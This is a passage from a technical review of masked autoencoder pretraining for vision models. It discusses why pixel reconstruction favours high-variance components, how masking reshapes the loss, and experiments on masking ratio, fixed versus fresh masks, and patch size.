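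Balestriero and LeCun also measured how well a linear model can predict the labels from the first $K$ principal components, and the results fit this reading. For background-free images, $K$ equal to 20% of the input dimension was enough for strong alignment. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was less aligned than the ten-class CIFAR-10. On TinyImagenet the measure rose only in proportion to $K$, so each component carries about the same share of the linearly readable label information, however much pixel variance it has. The bottom components together carry more of this information than the top ones largely because there are so many of them.

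That still hurts an autoencoder with few features, which will use them to represent the top components. But "uninformative" is too strong a word for those components, because 45% accuracy on 200 classes is 90 times chance.

The filtering experiment also involves no reconstruction. The classifier was trained with labels on images that a fixed filter had already changed. The experiment shows where information about the classes lies, which is enough to determine what class information a linear autoencoder's features lose. A masked autoencoder doesn't have to keep the top principal components, so the result applies to it only if its loss favours the same directions.

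### The order of learning

Balestriero and LeCun trained unmasked deep autoencoders, some with convolutional layers and others with fully connected layers. During training, they projected the reconstructed images onto the principal components of the original data. The networks reproduced the top components early and the bottom ones much later.

In a linear model, gradient descent learns a component in a time roughly inversely proportional to its variance, because the variance sets the size of the gradient. Balestriero and LeCun prove that their linear analysis also describes a nonlinear network with a high-capacity encoder at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear.

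They say that variance declines exponentially and that the bottom components are learned exponentially more slowly. Under the $k^{-a}$ model, the delay is shorter but still severe. The hundredth component would take about 1,600 times as long to learn as the first at $a=1.6$, and 10,000 times as long at $a=2$.

They use this slow learning of low-variance detail to explain why masked autoencoders need such long training. Their experiment used no masking, however, and He and colleagues point to a simpler factor, which is that an MAE encoder processes only 25% of the patches in each pass, while a contrastive method such as MoCo v3 processes two complete views of every image. MAE was still improving after 1,600 passes, which amount to 400 complete images per photograph. MoCo v3 levels off after 300 passes, or 600 complete images. Some of MAE's long schedule may therefore make up for how little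 of each image the encoder receives, and neither group separates this effect from the slow learning of low-variance detail.

### Equal error and different accuracy

The third claim is that reconstruction error doesn't determine the features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of ResNet34 autoencoders on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to distinguish. They trained one autoencoder in each pair only to reconstruct images. They trained the other with the same settings but added the loss of a linear classifier that predicted the labels from its features. The two reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, and their reconstructions looked alike. Across the models, classification accuracy at a given reconstruction error ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. In the conference abstract, Balestriero and LeCun give a narrower range, 60% to 86%.

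The paper's explanation follows from the first claim. If most class information lies in directions with little variance, a network with enough features can add or leave out those directions with almost no change in the error. The scrambling function $h$ also left the loss unchanged, but it kept all the information. Here some information seems to be missing, because even a nonlinear probe did much worse on the network trained without labels.

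The experiment shows that features good for classification are compatible with low error. It is weaker evidence of which features a network learns without labels, because the better network was trained with them. Two networks trained on reconstruction alone might differ much less. Neither network in the experiment was trained on masked inputs, so the result doesn't show how widely masked models can differ.

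In *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, an undergraduate thesis supervised by Balestriero, Ghandikota trained 586 masked Vision Transformers on Imagenette with two encoder sizes, five decoders and 75% masking. The loss was the reconstruction error plus $\alpha$ times a classification loss, with 13 values of $\alpha$ from $-1$ to $1$. Negative values push the features away from the labels. Among models with nearly equal reconstruction error, accuracy varied by 56 to 65 percentage points, and the rank correlation between error and accuracy stayed near zero.

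Most of that spread again comes from the labels. Runs with positive $\alpha$ reached 73–75%, while runs with negative $\alpha$ and plain masked autoencoders ($\alpha=0$) stayed at 9–11%, which is about chance for ten classes. Such low scores are suspicious, because a linear classifier on raw pixels would normally do better. One possible cause is that the classifier is trained jointly with the encoder. If Ghandikota measured accuracy with that classifier, the classifier would receive no training signal at $\alpha=0$, and its score would not measure the quality of the features. Until someone trains a new probe on these encoders, the 586 runs add little to the evidence about ordinary MAE.

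### What a mask changes in the loss

All three claims concern reconstruction of the complete input. Masking changes what lowers the error, and for any network, linear or not, one identity shows how. Let $x_M$ be the hidden pixels, $x_V$ the visible ones and $g(x_V)$ the network's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb E\lVert x_M-g(x_V)\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert x_M-\mathbb E[x_M\mid x_V]\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert \mathbb E[x_M\mid x_V]-g(x_V)\rVert^2$$

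The first term is the variation in the hidden pixels that the visible ones do not determine, and it is the same for every network. Training can lower only the second term, by moving the prediction toward the average of all the hidden contents that fit the visible pixels.

In a photograph of a dog on gravel, the exact positions of the stones account for a lot of pixel variance. An unmasked autoencoder lowers its error by storing those positions. With masking, the positions of stones in one patch are almost useless for predicting those in a distant patch, so storing them doesn't help.

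For a linear autoencoder with one feature, this is the effect that removes the diagonal of $\Sigma$ from the pull on the feature, and the derivation is short. Let the feature have weights $w_i$, which the encoder and decoder share. The prediction for a hidden coordinate $i$ is $w_i\sum_j w_jx_j$, where the sum runs over visible coordinates $j$. Expanding the squared error on the hidden coordinates gives a cross term

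$$-2\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{visible}}w_iw_j\,x_ix_j$$

which is the only part that can lower the loss. If the mask hides each coordinate independently with probability $m$, a pair of different coordinates appears in this sum with probability $m(1-m)$. A coordinate never appears paired with itself, because it can't be hidden and visible at once. Averaging over images and masks leaves

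$$-2m(1-m)\,w^\top(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,w$$

Medina Moreira and colleagues call the quantity after $-2$ the reward. A coordinate earns none of it for its own variance.

The rest of the expansion is a penalty that still contains the noise. When a feature relies on a noisy visible coordinate, the noise enters the predictions for all hidden coordinates and raises their error.

In the three-coordinate example, the reward for a unit-length feature $r$ is proportional to $2r_1r_2$, which is 0 for the third coordinate and reaches its maximum of 1 at the shared direction. The table gives the exact errors for the best version of each feature when each coordinate is hidden with probability 0.75. These errors confirm that the masked loss is now lower for the signal.

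| The single feature encodes | No mask | Masked, error on all coordinates | Masked, error on hidden coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third coordinate (noise) | 2.40 | 9.15 | 8.55 |
| The shared signal | 9.20 | 10.57 | 8.24 |

In the last column, a feature for the third coordinate is useless because nothing visible predicts that coordinate when it is hidden. The shared feature helps when exactly one of the first two coordinates is hidden, since predicting the hidden one as 0.83 times the visible one lowers its expected squared error from 1.2 to 0.37. The total loss still falls by less than 4%, because the first two coordinates are often hidden together and the noise of the third dominates the error.

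With only two informative coordinates, the full loss also does not depend on how the feature divides its weight between them, because only the product $w_1w_2$ enters the predictions. Every minimum puts zero weight on the third coordinate.

The middle column shows that hiding coordinates isn't enough if the loss also scores the visible ones. The feature for the third coordinate can then lower the error by copying that coordinate's value whenever it is visible. In this example, that feature beats the shared feature at every masking ratio. The linear model of Bisulco and colleagues also scores all coordinates, so its solution can still favour a high-variance coordinate. The same mechanism may explain why MAE and SimMIM lost accuracy when the loss included visible patches.

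Hiding part of the input also differs from adding noise to it. Balestriero and LeCun prove that a linear autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise, of equal strength in every pixel, leads to the same classifier as one trained without noise. The noise adds its variance $\sigma^2$ to every eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and leaves the directions unchanged. The autoencoder then ranks each direction by $\lambda^2/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, which rises with $\lambda$, so it keeps the same top components. In the three-coordinate example with $\sigma^2=1$, the scores are 8.1 for the third coordinate and 1.5 for the shared signal.

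Masking changes the ranking of features, but not always for the better. In linear calculations, it improved the features' alignment with the labels on CIFAR-100, mostly when there were few features. On handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification were already well aligned, almost every form of masking made the alignment worse.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that the advantage in the three-coordinate example survives in high dimensions and with a limited number of images. In their model, coordinate $i$ of an image is

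$$x_i=\sqrt{\beta/d}\;s\,u_i+\sqrt{\gamma_i}\,z_i$$

$s$ is the image's value of the shared signal, $u$ is the direction of that signal, $\beta$ is its strength, and $z_i$ is independent Gaussian noise. Each coordinate $i$ has its own noise variance $\gamma_i$, which is the same for all images. The later task is to predict the sign of $s$.

The theorem applies as the number of coordinates $d$ and the number of images $n$ grow together with a fixed ratio $\alpha=n/d$. It assumes that

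- $s$ and the entries of $u$ are Gaussian;
- the noise variances come independently from one fixed distribution with mean 1, a positive lower bound and a finite second moment;
- $\beta$ is positive, and the masking probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, the masked autoencoder works once $\alpha$ exceeds some finite value. With probability approaching 1, every global minimum of its loss, averaged exactly over all masks, then has a squared cosine with $u$ that stays above a positive constant. The proof first shows that, with unlimited data, the signal direction has lower loss than every direction that has little overlap with it. It then shows that, with enough images per coordinate, random fluctuations can't reverse that order.

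Under one further condition, PCA fails at every fixed $\alpha$, and its squared cosine with $u$ goes to zero. The condition holds if the noise variances have no upper limit. As the number of coordinates grows, the noisiest one then becomes noisier without bound, and the first principal component follows it. It also holds for some distributions with a largest value $\gamma_+$, namely those with

$$\beta\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_+-\gamma}\right]<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\gamma^2}{(\gamma_+-\gamma)^2}\right]=\infty$$

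The first inequality keeps the signal too weak to stand out above the noisiest coordinates, and the second is a regularity condition on the noise. In one distribution simulated by Medina Moreira and colleagues, the noise variances lie between 0.25 and 2.5, and the first inequality becomes $\beta<1.125$. The variance along $u$ (signal plus average noise) is then less than 2.125, while some coordinates have noise variance close to 2.5.

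Unequal noise is essential here. If every coordinate has the same noise variance, the diagonal of the noise covariance subtracts the same amount from every direction, which leaves the ranking unchanged. PCA then finds the signal once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/\beta^2$. Medina Moreira and colleagues obtain the same threshold for the masked autoencoder with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

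The theorem is about global minima, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches them. It covers a network with one linear feature and a mask that hides single coordinates instead of patches. Some variants of PCA can also find the signal, without masking, by correcting for the diagonal directly. In the simulations, though, the masked autoencoder recovered the signal better than the two variants that Medina Moreira and colleagues compared it with. They also trained image networks, and in the unmasked ones accuracy could worsen as reconstruction error fell.

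### Nuisances that patches share

For photographs, the most important assumption is that the noise is independent across patches. Any variation that affects several patches at once produces covariances between them, and the reward depends on these covariances in the same way as on any others.

Suppose we add a fourth coordinate to the example, and the third and fourth coordinates share a nuisance of variance 8. Each also has independent noise of variance 1, so each still has variance 9. The reward for the direction $(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ is now 8, against 1 for the signal, so the masked autoencoder selects the nuisance, as PCA does.

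Photographs contain many such nuisances. Evening light can tint every patch yellow, and a blurred lens can soften them all. In the picture of the dog, the positions of the stones are unpredictable, but the gravel has the same colour and coarseness across the whole background. A visible patch of gravel therefore lets the model predict most of a hidden patch's average appearance, so the encoder lowers the loss by representing gravel well. The gravel's appearance is a nuisance if the later task is to name the dog's breed, but not if it is to recognize the type of terrain.

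The masked loss can also fail to reward informative features, because it doesn't reward keeping a detail found in only one patch, even if that detail determines the label. For example, a coloured ring on a bird's leg may identify the individual bird, but the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the ring's colour if nothing else in the picture predicts it.

He and colleagues reported a result consistent with the first problem when they added colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the whole image, to the random cropping in MAE's pretraining. Jitter changes the colours of all patches of an image in the same irrelevant way, so the visible patches help predict the colours of the hidden ones. Fine-tuned accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.3% and linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%. He and colleagues don't explain these drops, which could also have happened because jitter makes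 the training images less like the test images.

### Changing the target

If the weighting by pixel variance matters, changing the target should change the features. He and colleagues pretrained ViT-Large separately on each of four targets, keeping all other settings the same.

| Target for each hidden patch | Fine-tuned accuracy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| Pixels normalized within the patch | 85.4% | 73.9% |
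| The 96 largest PCA coefficients of the patch | 84.6% | 72.3% |
| Discrete tokens | 85.3% | 71.6% |

The PCA target is the closest test of the idea that low-variance detail matters. It keeps only the 96 highest-variance PCA coefficients of each patch's 768. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points with fine-tuning and 1.2 points with a linear probe. With raw pixels, an error in a patch's pattern counts in proportion to the patch's variance $\sigma_i^2$, so a patch with a standard deviation of 0.2 has 100 times the weight of one with 0.02. Normalization gives them equal weight and removes overall brightness, one of the properties that neighbouring patches share most. It raised both fine-tuning and linear-probe accuracy. He and colleagues conclude from the two results that the high-frequency components, meaning the fine detail, are useful.

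The directions of the effects agree with Balestriero and LeCun's argument, but the effects are small. Removing 672 of the target's 768 dimensions still produced nearly the same features. One reason may be that PCA within a patch is a much milder filter than PCA on a whole image, because 96 coefficients can describe much of the detail in 16×16 pixels. Another may be that the dropped coefficients contributed little to the squared error, so removing them changed the training signal only slightly.

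Normalization made a bigger difference on segmentation, which requires a label for every pixel. On the ADE20K benchmark, ViT-Large scored 53.6 with normalized pixels and 51.8 with raw ones, where 100 means perfect overlap with the true regions.

The token target, which comes from BEiT, replaces squared error altogether. Its codes come from a network that OpenAI pretrained on 250 million images for its image generator DALL·E. Tokens gave 0.4 points higher accuracy than raw pixels after fine-tuning, but 1.9 points lower with a linear probe. He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between tokens and normalized pixels after fine-tuning across classification, detection and segmentation. The target mattered more in BEiT, whose encoder also processes the mask tokens. When He and colleagues ran BEiT's code with ViT-Large, it scored 85.2% with tokens and 83.5% with pixels.

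Tokens still describe a patch's appearance, and neighbouring patches of gravel tend to have related codes. A further step is to predict features that a network has learned. *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) theoretically compares this approach with reconstruction.

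## Masking ratio

The masking ratio determines how much of the image the network can use to predict the target. MAE's default of 75% comes from experiments on ImageNet. In later experiments with other images, smaller datasets and other tasks, the best ratio has ranged from 40% to 90%.

### What a higher ratio changes

At a higher masking ratio, the average hidden patch is further from the nearest visible one. When MAE hides 50% of its 14×14 grid, nearly every hidden patch that isn't on the border has at least one visible patch among its eight neighbours. At 90%, about 43% of these hidden patches have no visible neighbours, so the network must predict them from patches at least two steps away.

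Less context also raises the lowest error that any network can reach. Let $V$ be the set of visible patches, $V'$ the smaller set that remains after the program hides some more, and $x_i$ a patch that is hidden in both cases. Then

$$\mathbb E\lVert x_i-\mathbb E[x_i\mid x_{V'}]\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert x_i-\mathbb E[x_i\mid x_V]\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert \mathbb E[x_i\mid x_V]-\mathbb E[x_i\mid x_{V'}]\rVert^2$$

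The first term on the right is the error floor with the larger visible set. The second term can't be negative, so hiding more patches never lowers the floor.

The row of grey pixels shows how much the best possible error can rise as the masking ratio increases. Suppose the program cuts the row into patches of 16 pixels and hides each patch independently with probability $m$. A hidden patch lies in a run of $j$ hidden patches with probability $j\,m^{j-1}(1-m)^2$. The formula for a single gap gives the best possible error for a run of $16j$ pixels, and averaging over $j$ with these probabilities gives the last column below.

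| Masking ratio | Visible patches in MAE's grid | Interior hidden patches with no visible neighbour | Lowest possible error in the row of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 176 | under 0.01% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 147 | under 0.01% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 98 | 0.3% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 49 | 9% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 19 | 43% | 0.89 |

This is why errors at different ratios cannot be compared directly. In the row, a network with an error of 0.60 at a 25% ratio has missed much of what it could have predicted, while a network with an error of 0.78 at 75% is close to the lowest possible error.

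Correcting the loss for the masking ratio helps only partly. Medina Moreira and colleagues subtract the loss of a network that always predicts zero, which in their model grows with the ratio and is much larger than the part of the loss that depends on the learned feature. But the tasks at different ratios still aren't equally hard after this subtraction. In the row of pixels, a perfect network improves on guessing the mean by 0.59 at 25% masking but by only 0.11 at 90%.

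Kong and colleagues instead gave every model the same test. They ran MAEs trained at different masking ratios on unmasked images and compared the outputs with the originals. Between 10% and 75%, higher ratios preserved more of the original's structure, while lower ratios tended to give a smaller pixel error. The model trained at 90% also did well on pixel error. This test makes the models comparable, but on a task they weren't trained to do. He and colleagues note that an MAE reproduces visible patches poorly because the loss leaves them out.

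### The sweeps on ImageNet

Kaiming He and colleagues varied the masking ratio for ViT-Large and found that it affected linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy differently. Linear-probe accuracy climbed steadily from 54.6% at the lightest masking to 73.5% at a 75% masking ratio, then fell. Fine-tuned accuracy was nearly flat at masking ratios between 40% and 80%, and at every ratio it stayed above the 82.5% that the same network reaches when trained from scratch.

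Decoder depth also affected linear probing much more than fine-tuning. With one decoder block instead of eight, linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. He et al. explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstruction, and that fine-tuning can adapt them to recognition but a linear probe cannot. The same explanation may apply to the masking ratio.

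Kong and colleagues repeated the sweep with the smaller ViT-Base, training each model for 800 passes through ImageNet. They also tested each encoder on COCO by building an object detector on it and fine-tuning the whole network. The COCO score is average precision for predicted boxes, from 0 to 100.

| Masking ratio | Linear probe on ImageNet | COCO box score | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 30.5 | 0.135 |
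| 25% | 53.6% | 32.4 | 0.255 |
| 50% | 60.1% | 34.9 | 0.246 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 39.7 | 0.256 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 37.2 | 0.201 |

The 75% model did best on both accuracy tests, although its encoder processed only 49 patches per image, against 176 for the 10% model. Its COCO detection score was also 9.2 points higher than the 10% model's, so fine-tuning does not always hide the effect of the ratio. Kong and colleagues trained the detectors for only 45 epochs because of limited computing power, and a longer schedule might have narrowed the gap.

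The last column shows shape bias, measured on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score is higher when a classifier relies on shape. Kong and colleagues interpret the lower scores at 10% and 90% as a sign that extreme ratios make a model rely on texture. Shape bias follows accuracy only loosely. The 25% and 75% models have almost the same shape bias, but their linear probe accuracies differ by 14 points.

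A robustness test in the same paper gives better support for the texture reading. Kong and colleagues ran the ImageNet probes, without retraining, on renditions of the same classes that lack ordinary texture. The 90% model scored 2.9 points higher than the 50% model on ImageNet, but 3.3 points lower (19.1% against 22.4%) on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings and similar renditions, and 2.1 points lower on black-and-white sketches. The 75% model scored highest on all of these sets.

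### A theory in which both extremes fail

Kong and colleagues explain the fall on both sides of 75% with their theory of hidden causes, in which an MAE recovers the smallest set of causes that links the masked patches to the visible ones. A tree with four patches shows how the mask determines that set.

The top cause $z_1$, "dog", produces two lower causes, $z_2$ for the head and $z_3$ for the body. The head produces patches $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the body produces $x_3$ and $x_4$. Each step also adds independent noise, which accounts for details such as how the fur lies.

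The search for the linking causes starts at each hidden patch and moves up the tree to the first cause that also produced a visible patch. That cause is added to a set. After every hidden patch has been traced, the procedure removes any cause that has a descendant in the set lying between it and a visible patch. The theory allows this because it assumes that the lower cause already contains all the information in the higher one.

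| Hidden patches | Share hidden | Causes that link hidden and visible |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 25% | $z_2$ (head) |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 50% | $z_1$ (dog) |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 50% | $z_2$ and $z_3$ (head, body) |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 75% | $z_3$ (body) |

With only $x_1$ hidden, the other half of the head is visible, so the climb stops at "head". With both head patches hidden, the climb continues to "dog". With three patches hidden, the climb from $x_1$ and $x_2$ again reaches "dog", but $x_3$ contributes "body", which lies between "dog" and the one visible patch $x_4$, so the rule drops "dog". Low ratios fail here because the mask is too small to cover a whole part, and high ratios fail because too few patches stay visible to make up a whole part.

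Of the six masks that hide two patches, only two select "dog", and none of the masks that hide one or three patches do. Selecting "dog" becomes less likely as the tree grows. Suppose "dog" has 49 parts of four patches each. A mask selects "dog" alone only if it hides each part completely or leaves it completely visible. If the program hides each patch independently with probability 0.75, the probability of this is about 32% for one part and about $10^{-24}$ for all 49. On such a tree, the theory predicts part-level features at 75% masking too.

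Kong and colleagues conclude that random masking makes high-level causes hard to learn, and they offer this as a reason why contrastive methods do better on linear probes. Their theory shows how masking ratios that are too low or too high can both lead to poor features, and they conclude the same about masking units that are too small or too large. The theory gives no formula for the best ratio.

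The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- *Every cause and every patch is an invertible function of its parents and its own noise.* This is the least plausible assumption for images. It implies that each patch determines its parent, the parent's parent and so on up to the top, so that one visible patch of black fur would be enough to tell a dog from a cat.
- *Patches do not influence one another directly.* This one is mild, because a shared cause can account for an outline that runs from one patch into the next.
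- *The encoder is part of an invertible function, the decoder is locally invertible almost everywhere, and their dimensions match those of the linking causes.* A real encoder has a fixed width, while the linking causes change with every mask.
- *The network reproduces the joint distribution of hidden and visible patches.* MAE's squared error rewards only the average of all contents that fit the visible patches. Kong and colleagues treat the decoder's mask token and position embeddings as random in order to produce varied outputs, although they are deterministic in MAE.

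The first assumption also weakens the theory's explanation of the features. If "body" determines "dog", an encoder that recovers "body" has kept the class along with more detail. Explaining a drop in linear-probe accuracy then requires a further argument about how easily a linear layer can separate the class from that detail.

In the sweep by Kong and colleagues, the model trained by masking 90% of the image came second of five on both the linear probe and COCO, and its shape bias was closer to that of the 75% model than to that of the 10% model. These results don't support the claim that a 90% model resembles a 10% model. A simpler explanation for the modest drop past 75% is that a smaller share of the hidden content can be predicted, so the encoder has less to learn from.

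### Data and tasks that favour other ratios

The linear MAE gives a different reason to expect that no single masking ratio is always best. Bisulco and colleagues found that raising the ratio $m$ made each predicted pixel depend on a wider area of the input. In their solution, as $m$ grows, the matrix $V$ moves toward its block-diagonal part, which holds only the correlations within patches. The encoder multiplies by $V^{-1}$, so at high ratios it cancels the correlations within each patch and leaves those between patches.

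They tested this by using the features to predict an image's response to a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out over a width $\sigma$. Changing $\sigma$ let them set the spatial scale of the task. For small $\sigma$, models trained with different masking ratios performed similarly. As $\sigma$ grew, the response depended on pixels further apart, and models trained with high ratios performed better than the others. This suggests that a suitable masking ratio depends on how far apart the relevant information is in the image.

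In a sweep of masking ratios on astronomical images, one task did best with a high ratio and another with a low one. Prasha, Rachmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Autoencoder Pretraining on Strong-Lensing Images for Joint Dark-Matter Model Classification*, pretrained a small ViT on simulated images of galaxies whose light a nearer galaxy has bent into arcs. They then fine-tuned it to classify which of three dark-matter scenarios produced an image, and to sharpen 16×16 images to 64×64. They scored the sharpened images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that rises as squared error falls.

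| Pretraining | Reconstruction loss | Classification accuracy | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% hidden | 0.0026 | 79.4% | 34.0 dB |
| 90% hidden | 0.0045 | 88.7% | 32.7 dB |
| None | | 82.5% | 33.0 dB |

The encoder with the lower loss classified worse than a network with no pretraining. Some of the difference in loss must come from the easier task at 50% masking, so the comparison does not show that better prediction damaged the features. Still, choosing the encoder with the lower loss would have meant choosing the worse one for classification. That encoder did better at sharpening, which resembles the pretraining task. On structural similarity, a second measure of image quality, the two encoders were nearly tied and neither beat training from scratch.

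The evidence covers only two ratios, and other settings also had a large effect on the results. An earlier run by Prasha and colleagues at 75% masking, with a different configuration, reached 67.2% accuracy after fine-tuning. A linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's features scored 34.1%, about chance for three classes.

In one study of brain scans, masking ratios below 75% worked better. Beltran-Urbano, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICHOR*, pretrained a three-dimensional MAE on 11,405 maps of blood flow in the brain, each cut into 512 cubes. They then adapted the encoder to distinguish 44 people with cognitive impairment and signs of Alzheimer's disease from 103 unimpaired people without those signs. The AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 76.7% with 25% masking, 78.9% with 50% and 71.9% with 75%, compared with 68.2%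 for a randomly initialized network.

The reconstructions looked sharper as the ratio rose, but the highest ratio gave the worst classifier of the three. Beltran-Urbano and colleagues suggest that light masking makes the task uninformative and that heavy masking leaves too little context. With so few people, though, the order of the three ratios is uncertain. By the usual approximation, the sampling error of such an AUC is about four points, more than the gap between 25% and 50% and over half the gap between 50% and 75%. The paper also reports this comparison for only one of its four tasks.

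The number of pretraining images may matter too. In the bachelor's thesis *Reducing data in visual AI* (Delft University of Technology), Terziev (2026) pretrained a very small ViT on nested subsets of Tiny ImageNet at masking ratios of 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%. Terziev evaluated the features with a linear probe on the Tiny ImageNet validation images and averaged each result over two runs.

With 1,000 images, a 62.5% masking ratio did slightly better than 75%. With 4,000, it led by about 1.3 percentage points, and 87.5% trailed 75% by about 2.0. At 16,000 images, 62.5% and 75% were practically tied. At 64,000, 75% was best and 87.5% had overtaken 62.5%. Terziev's explanation is that a small dataset must provide more training signal per image, and a lighter mask leaves more context to learn from.

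The trend is regular, but the differences are small and the setting is narrow. The runs on more than 16,000 images hit a limit of 100,000 training steps before their accuracy had levelled off, so the best ratio for large subsets might shift with longer training. For a final test on CIFAR-10, Terziev used only the ratio that had done better at each size, so that test did not compare ratios. Probe accuracy rose from 59.6% after pretraining on 1,000 images to 69.5% after pretraining on 100,000 images.

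The default ratio of 75% held up in *WaveMAE* (2025), a method for satellite images, where it gave the best or second-best result on every downstream task. A ratio of 60% did well at mapping burn scars but did worse on most other tasks, and 90% came close to 75% but was generally weaker. *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) reports a best ratio of only 40%, but its network reconstructs hidden features instead of pixels, as an auxiliary task while it learns to label street scenes.

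### Fixed and fresh masks

Two training runs with the same masking ratio can have different numbers of prediction problems. MAE draws a new random mask for each image at every pass. To vary the number of problems, Medina Moreira and colleagues instead drew $K$ random masks per image at the start and reused them throughout training. With $K=1$, the network predicts the same hidden patches from the same visible ones at every pass.

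In the ViT-Base runs, a linear probe reached 25.3% accuracy after pretraining with one fixed mask per image and 40.0% with fresh masks. These runs used the 100-class part of ImageNet, a 75% masking ratio, and 100 epochs of pretraining without random cropping and flipping. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap persisted when Medina Moreira and colleagues also removed cropping and flipping from the probe's training (26.2% against 42.0%). For a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10, with the same images throughout, accuracy generally rose as $K$ went from 1 to 32 and approached the result for fresh masks.

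Fixed masks make it easier to memorize answers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training error kept falling after the error on held-out images had levelled off or begun to rise. In the one-feature linear model, fresh masks gave a higher training error than fixed ones but a lower error on new images. Choosing between the two procedures by training error would give worse features than choosing by error on new images.

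The linear model also yields an estimate of what reusing masks costs. Let $\alpha_c$ be the number of images per coordinate at which the learned feature begins to align with the shared signal. For a weak signal of strength $\beta$ and noise variances $\gamma$, the replica method gives

$$\alpha_c\approx\frac{\mathbb E[\gamma^2]}{\beta^2}\left[1+\frac1K\left(\frac{1}{2m(1-m)}-1\right)\right]$$

With fresh masks, $K$ is effectively infinite and the bracket equals 1. With a single fixed mask, it is 2 at a ratio of 50%, 2.7 at 75% and 5.6 at 90%, so the network needs that many times as many images as with fresh masks. Each doubling of $K$ halves the excess over 1. The increase is largest at very low and very high ratios because each mask then leaves either few coordinates to predict or few to predict from. The formula doesn't explain Terziev's results on small datasets, because MAE draws fresh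 masks, for which the threshold is the same at every ratio.

Cropping and flipping hide the benefit of fresh masks because they change the prediction problem even when the mask is fixed. A fixed mask always covers the same grid positions, but a random crop places those positions over different parts of the photograph, so a patch that showed the dog's ear in one pass may show the wall behind it in the next. Restoring cropping and flipping therefore narrowed the gap mainly by improving the results with fixed masks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, fresh masks kept an advantage at high masking ratios, where reusing masks does the most harm according to the formula.

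Drawing new masks at every pass does not always make up for the lack of random cropping. He et al. drew new masks this way, but without cropping their linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.7% and their fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 84.0%. Medina Moreira et al. found that, at suitable masking ratios, new masks alone came close to the accuracy of new masks with cropping and flipping. Their dataset was about a tenth the size of ImageNet and their training was much shorter, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

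Text shows the same diminishing returns. Medina Moreira and colleagues trained a medium-sized BERT with 15% of the tokens hidden and fine-tuned it on eight language tasks. Its average score was 62.7 with one fixed mask per text, 65.8 with ten, and 66.4 with fresh masks.

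## Patch size and mask shape

Masks that hide the same share of an image can create very different prediction tasks. With scattered single patches, almost every hidden pixel is close to a visible one, while the centre of a single block of the same area is far from any visible pixel. Varying the size and shape of the masked regions is therefore a good test of the interpolation shortcut. The results are easy to misread, because papers use "patch size" for three different quantities.

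### Three sizes under one name

The *network's patch* is the square of pixels that becomes one token. Its size determines how many tokens the encoder handles, and so how much computation the encoder needs and how finely it can represent the image. The *masking unit* determines how far a hidden pixel can be from the nearest visible one. The *predicted patch* is the square of pixels the network produces from one output vector.

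MAE uses 16×16-pixel patches as its input tokens, masking units and prediction targets. Reducing the patch size to 8×8 gives the network four times as many tokens, makes each masked square smaller, and cuts the number of values predicted from each output vector from 768 to 192. If the features get better or worse, that experiment alone can't show which change was responsible.

SimMIM separates the sizes of the input token, the masking unit and the predicted square. Xie and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a Swin Transformer, a network that starts with small tokens and merges neighbouring ones in stages until each covers 32×32 pixels. Each output vector always predicts a 32×32 square, so they could change the masking unit without changing anything else.

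They also varied how much detail the model had to predict by shrinking the true image before comparing it with the output. When the whole image was shrunk to 12×12 pixels, each output vector predicted 12 numbers instead of 3,072, and fine-tuned accuracy was 82.7%, against 82.8% at the full resolution of 192×192. Accuracy dropped to 82.3% with a 6×6 target, which has one colour for each 32×32 square. Classification after fine-tuning seems to need very little pixel detail in the target, and the size of the holes had a larger effect on accuracy.

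### SimMIM's sweep and the distance to visible pixels

For the masking sweep, Xie and colleagues pretrained the base-size network, Swin-B, on ImageNet for 100 epochs and then fine-tuned it on the labels. The table gives its accuracy for random masks.

| Masking unit | 40% hidden | 60% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 pixels | 81.9% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| 8×8 pixels | 82.0% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
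| 16×16 pixels | 82.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| 32×32 pixels | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

Small masked patches gave higher accuracy as the masking ratio rose, but patches of 4 and 8 pixels never matched the best results of larger ones. Patches of 32 pixels reached the highest accuracy, 83.0%, at a 50% ratio, and stayed at or above 82.7% at ratios from 10% to 70%. Patches of 64 pixels did slightly worse, with 82.6% at ratios of 10% and 20%.

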